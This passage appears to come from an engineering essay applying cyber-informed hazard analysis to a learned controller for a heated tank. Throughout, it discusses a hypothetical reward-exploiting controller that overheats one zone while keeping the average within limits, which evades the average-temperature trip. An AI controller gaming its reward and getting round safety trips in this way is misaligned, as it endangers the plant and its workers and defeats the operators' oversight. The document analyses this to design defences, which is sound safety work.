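or one in 2,000. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, point out that past reliability says little about a safeguard that an attacker can switch off. They recommend giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard he could reach digitally. An intruder on the control network could silence the alarm but could not reach the trip. If he overheats both zones, the chance that nothing stops him is therefore 0.005, or one in 200.

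This rule gives the wrong answer if applied literally to the learned controller. The controller cannot reach the alarm or the trip, so both keep full credit and the calculated chance that nothing stops it is again one in 2,000. The actual chance is 1, because neither safeguard responds when the controller overheats zone B while the average temperature is 60 °C. The rule must also require a safeguard to measure the harmful quantity where the harm occurs. The average-temperature trip does not meet this requirement, but a separate trip for each zone does. The requirement also corrects the estimate for an intruder who heats only zone B.

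### Detect

When a controller misbehaves, there is no intrusion for network monitoring to detect. Monitoring can also miss damage done by an intruder, because some attacks manipulate equipment through legitimate control pathways and may involve no malware, as Control Global's *Engineering and network security* explains.

Lampe and Gold recommend using information about the control system's health, such as error codes and the state of its communications. These would look normal while the controller overheated zone B, because its hardware and software would be working as designed. They also recommend alarms with a local indication, which are more useful here. The trip already has its own thermometer in each zone. A small circuit could compare its reading with the controller's and light a lamp beside the tank whenever they differed by more than 10 °C.

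With the reward-exploiting controller, the lamp would come on when zone B was only about 65 °C. If the policy drifted by 0.1 °C a night in each zone, the difference would grow by 0.2 °C a night and the lamp would come on after 50 nights, half the time a fixed alarm at 70 °C would take. An intruder who falsified readings on the control network could not turn the lamp off.

The lamp would miss other faults. When the controller's thermometer in zone A sticks at 30 °C, the controller heats both zones alike, so the trip's thermometers agree with each other. To catch that fault, the owner would have to compare the controller's readings with the trip's. The lamp might also come on during an ordinary morning warm-up, when one zone heats faster than the other, and operators who saw this every day might start to ignore it.

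### Respond

The plant's own controller can usually keep running the tank after a security team cuts off an intruder, but if operators cut off the learned controller, something else has to take over or they have to shut the tank down.

The operators may not have long to respond. After an alarm at 70 °C, heater B at full power brings zone B to 90 °C in about 25 minutes, and they may spend some of that time wondering whether there is a good reason for the controller's actions. Switching both heaters off is a safe first move, since even at 95 °C zone B would cool below 90 °C within five minutes.

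Falling back on an ordinary PID loop for each zone to keep the tank running can make matters worse if nobody has tested the loops with the fault that prompted the switch. Suppose the operators switch to the PID loops when both zones are at 60 °C but zone A's thermometer is stuck at 30 °C. Zone B's loop holds 60 °C, while zone A's loop reads 30 °C and sends full power. If heater A is as powerful as heater B, zone A passes 90 °C after about 40 minutes and the liquid there starts to decompose. The trip acts only when the average reaches 80 °C, about 20 minutes later, when zone A is at 100 °C. The learned controller would have heated both zones alike, so the trip would have stopped the heating before any liquid decomposed.

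Giving the fallback its own thermometer would remove this shared fault, and a trip on each zone would limit the damage from other shared faults.

The handover needs care because a PID loop's integral term accumulates past error. If zone A's loop had been calculating on standby while the reward-exploiting controller held the zone at 25 °C, the loop would have built up a large demand for heat. Once it took over, it would keep the heater on well after the zone had reached 60 °C. Engineers normally prevent this by making the standby loop follow the commands the heater is receiving.

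Much of the advice for running a plant after a cyberattack also applies to a learned controller, almost unchanged. Lampe and Gold recommend a manual mode that a few people can operate, written procedures, regular practice and planning for "A Day Without Automation". For the tank, a drill could start with zone B already too hot, since operators are more likely to disconnect the controller then than during calm operation.

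### Recover

CCE distinguishes resuming operation, perhaps in a limited way, from fully restoring normal operation. Clean backups can help with both after an intrusion. If the policy itself is at fault, restoring a backup also restores the fault, and returning to an older version helps only if an update introduced the fault. The fallback can have the tank running again in minutes, but normal operation has to wait until engineers have corrected the reward or the simulator, retrained the policy and tested it. They can do this much faster if the owner has kept the reward, simulator version and training data behind each policy, as well as the policy file.

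In May, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to response and recovery in industrial control systems, citing the growing cyber threat to them. A recovery plan written only for that threat would probably have no step for correcting a learned controller's reward.

CCE's severity score has a similar gap. One of its six criteria is the owner's confidence in the system after restoring it. The value is 1 if the owner can restore the system and trusts the result, and 5 if the owner can restore it but doesn't trust it. After an intruder has been in the control network, 5 may be right. After the controller has overheated zone B, the owner has an intact backup and might enter 1, but that would be misleading because restoring the backup would bring back the policy that did the damage. Entering 1 instead of 5 lowers the weighted total by 8 points out of 70, though the order of the tank's two events would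 stay the same if both totals fell by 8.

### What hard limits cost

Security controls can introduce physical hazards. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* reports on a paper that documents cases of this. Freeman and colleagues warn that any design change may add risk and call for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before an owner makes one.

A physical limit on heater B's power reduces production time. With the outflow running as usual, a 200 kW heater warms zone B from 25 °C to 60 °C in about 26 minutes. A 110 kW heater needs about an hour, and a 75 kW heater nearly two hours and twenty minutes. If the tank starts cold every morning, using the 75 kW heater instead of the 200 kW one loses almost two hours of production a day, even if the controller never misbehaves.

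Separate trips for the two zones would cause more needless shutdowns. Suppose each thermometer gives a falsely high reading once in two years. With one thermometer per zone, the tank would trip without cause about once a year. With three per zone, and a trip only when two of the three agree, the tank would trip without cause about once in 120 years. This assumes that engineers replace a bad thermometer within a day and that the faults are independent, which they would not be if the whole batch had a manufacturing defect.

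Shutting down can also be dangerous. Suppose the liquid thickens below 40 °C. After a trip cuts both heaters, the zones cool from 60 °C to 40 °C in about 50 minutes. If the operators don't find the cause by then, thick liquid may block the outlet, and someone may have to open the pipework by hand. The policy may also have had little training in restarting a half-cold tank, because such restarts are unusual.

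Lampe and Gold would often prefer to keep a plant running in a restricted mode, partly because shutting down "may unintentionally reward adversarial intent". An intruder who wants to stop production could heat the tank until the plant trips, whereas the reward-exploiting controller normally loses score when that happens.

Restricted running is also safer after operators have disconnected a controller than after an intrusion. On the tank, the operators might hold both zones at 50 °C with PID loops and halve the output. An intruder still on the network could interfere with the PID loops too, whereas the disconnected controller has no other way to reach the heaters.

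### One analysis or two

It is debatable whether the owner needs a separate analysis for the controller. Koelemij says process safety starts by assuming that every actor can eventually be wrong, whether an operator, a sensor or an autonomous system. On that view, one analysis of the consequences covers them all. Wright and colleagues partly support this. They think traditional hazard studies are adequate in theory for finding dangerous deviations, provided the team develops every scenario fully and dismisses none because it looks unlikely.

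In practice, teams dismiss some scenarios. Freeman and colleagues tell teams to focus on the most plausible attacks. Wright and colleagues report that teams doing hazard studies often discard any scenario that needs several independent events at once.

Suppose the tank's owner relies on the 110 kW cap, which keeps zone B below about 83 °C at normal flow. On one day a year the outflow is so low that zone B loses only 1.2 kW per degree, and any steady power above 78 kW will eventually take it past 90 °C. Holding 60 °C on such a day takes only 42 kW, so overheating would need a fault in the heating as well. If such a fault occurs once in ten years, the two fall on the same day

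$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{365} \approx 0.00027 \text{ times a year}$$

or once in about 3,650 years, and the team would probably cross the scenario off.

The calculation assumed that low flow and excessive heating were independent, but with the reward-exploiting controller they coincide every year, because its policy keeps zone B hot at any flow. On the low-flow day, the controller can hold zone B at 95 °C with 84 kW, which is within the cap. Leaving heater A off still uses the least power to reach an average of 60 °C, because zone A loses more heat per degree.

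System-theoretic process analysis handles this better than most existing methods because it looks for commands that are unsafe in a particular context, even if no part has failed. For example, 84 kW holds zone B at a harmless 69 °C on an ordinary day but is dangerous on the low-flow day. Wright and colleagues compared six hazard methods with the twelve principles of cyber-informed engineering and found that this one covered the most, with seven. It leaves the user to work out how to treat a malicious adversary, which is a serious gap when the threat is an intruder but matters little when it is a reward-exploiting controller. None of the six methods covered the supply chain, through which an owner may receive both the policy and its updates.

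A single analysis can cover protection against both the intruder and the controller if the team identifies the harmful quantity in each zone and fits a physical limit to it. A trip on zone B works on the low-flow day as it does on any other. The other three functions depend on who is acting, so the owner needs separate controller scenarios for them, and for protection wherever a physical limit would cost too much.

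Engineers could list those scenarios by running the trained policy in the simulator at every flow likely in the tank and recording the highest temperature in each zone. If the simulator models low flow correctly, zone B will reach 95 °C in these runs.
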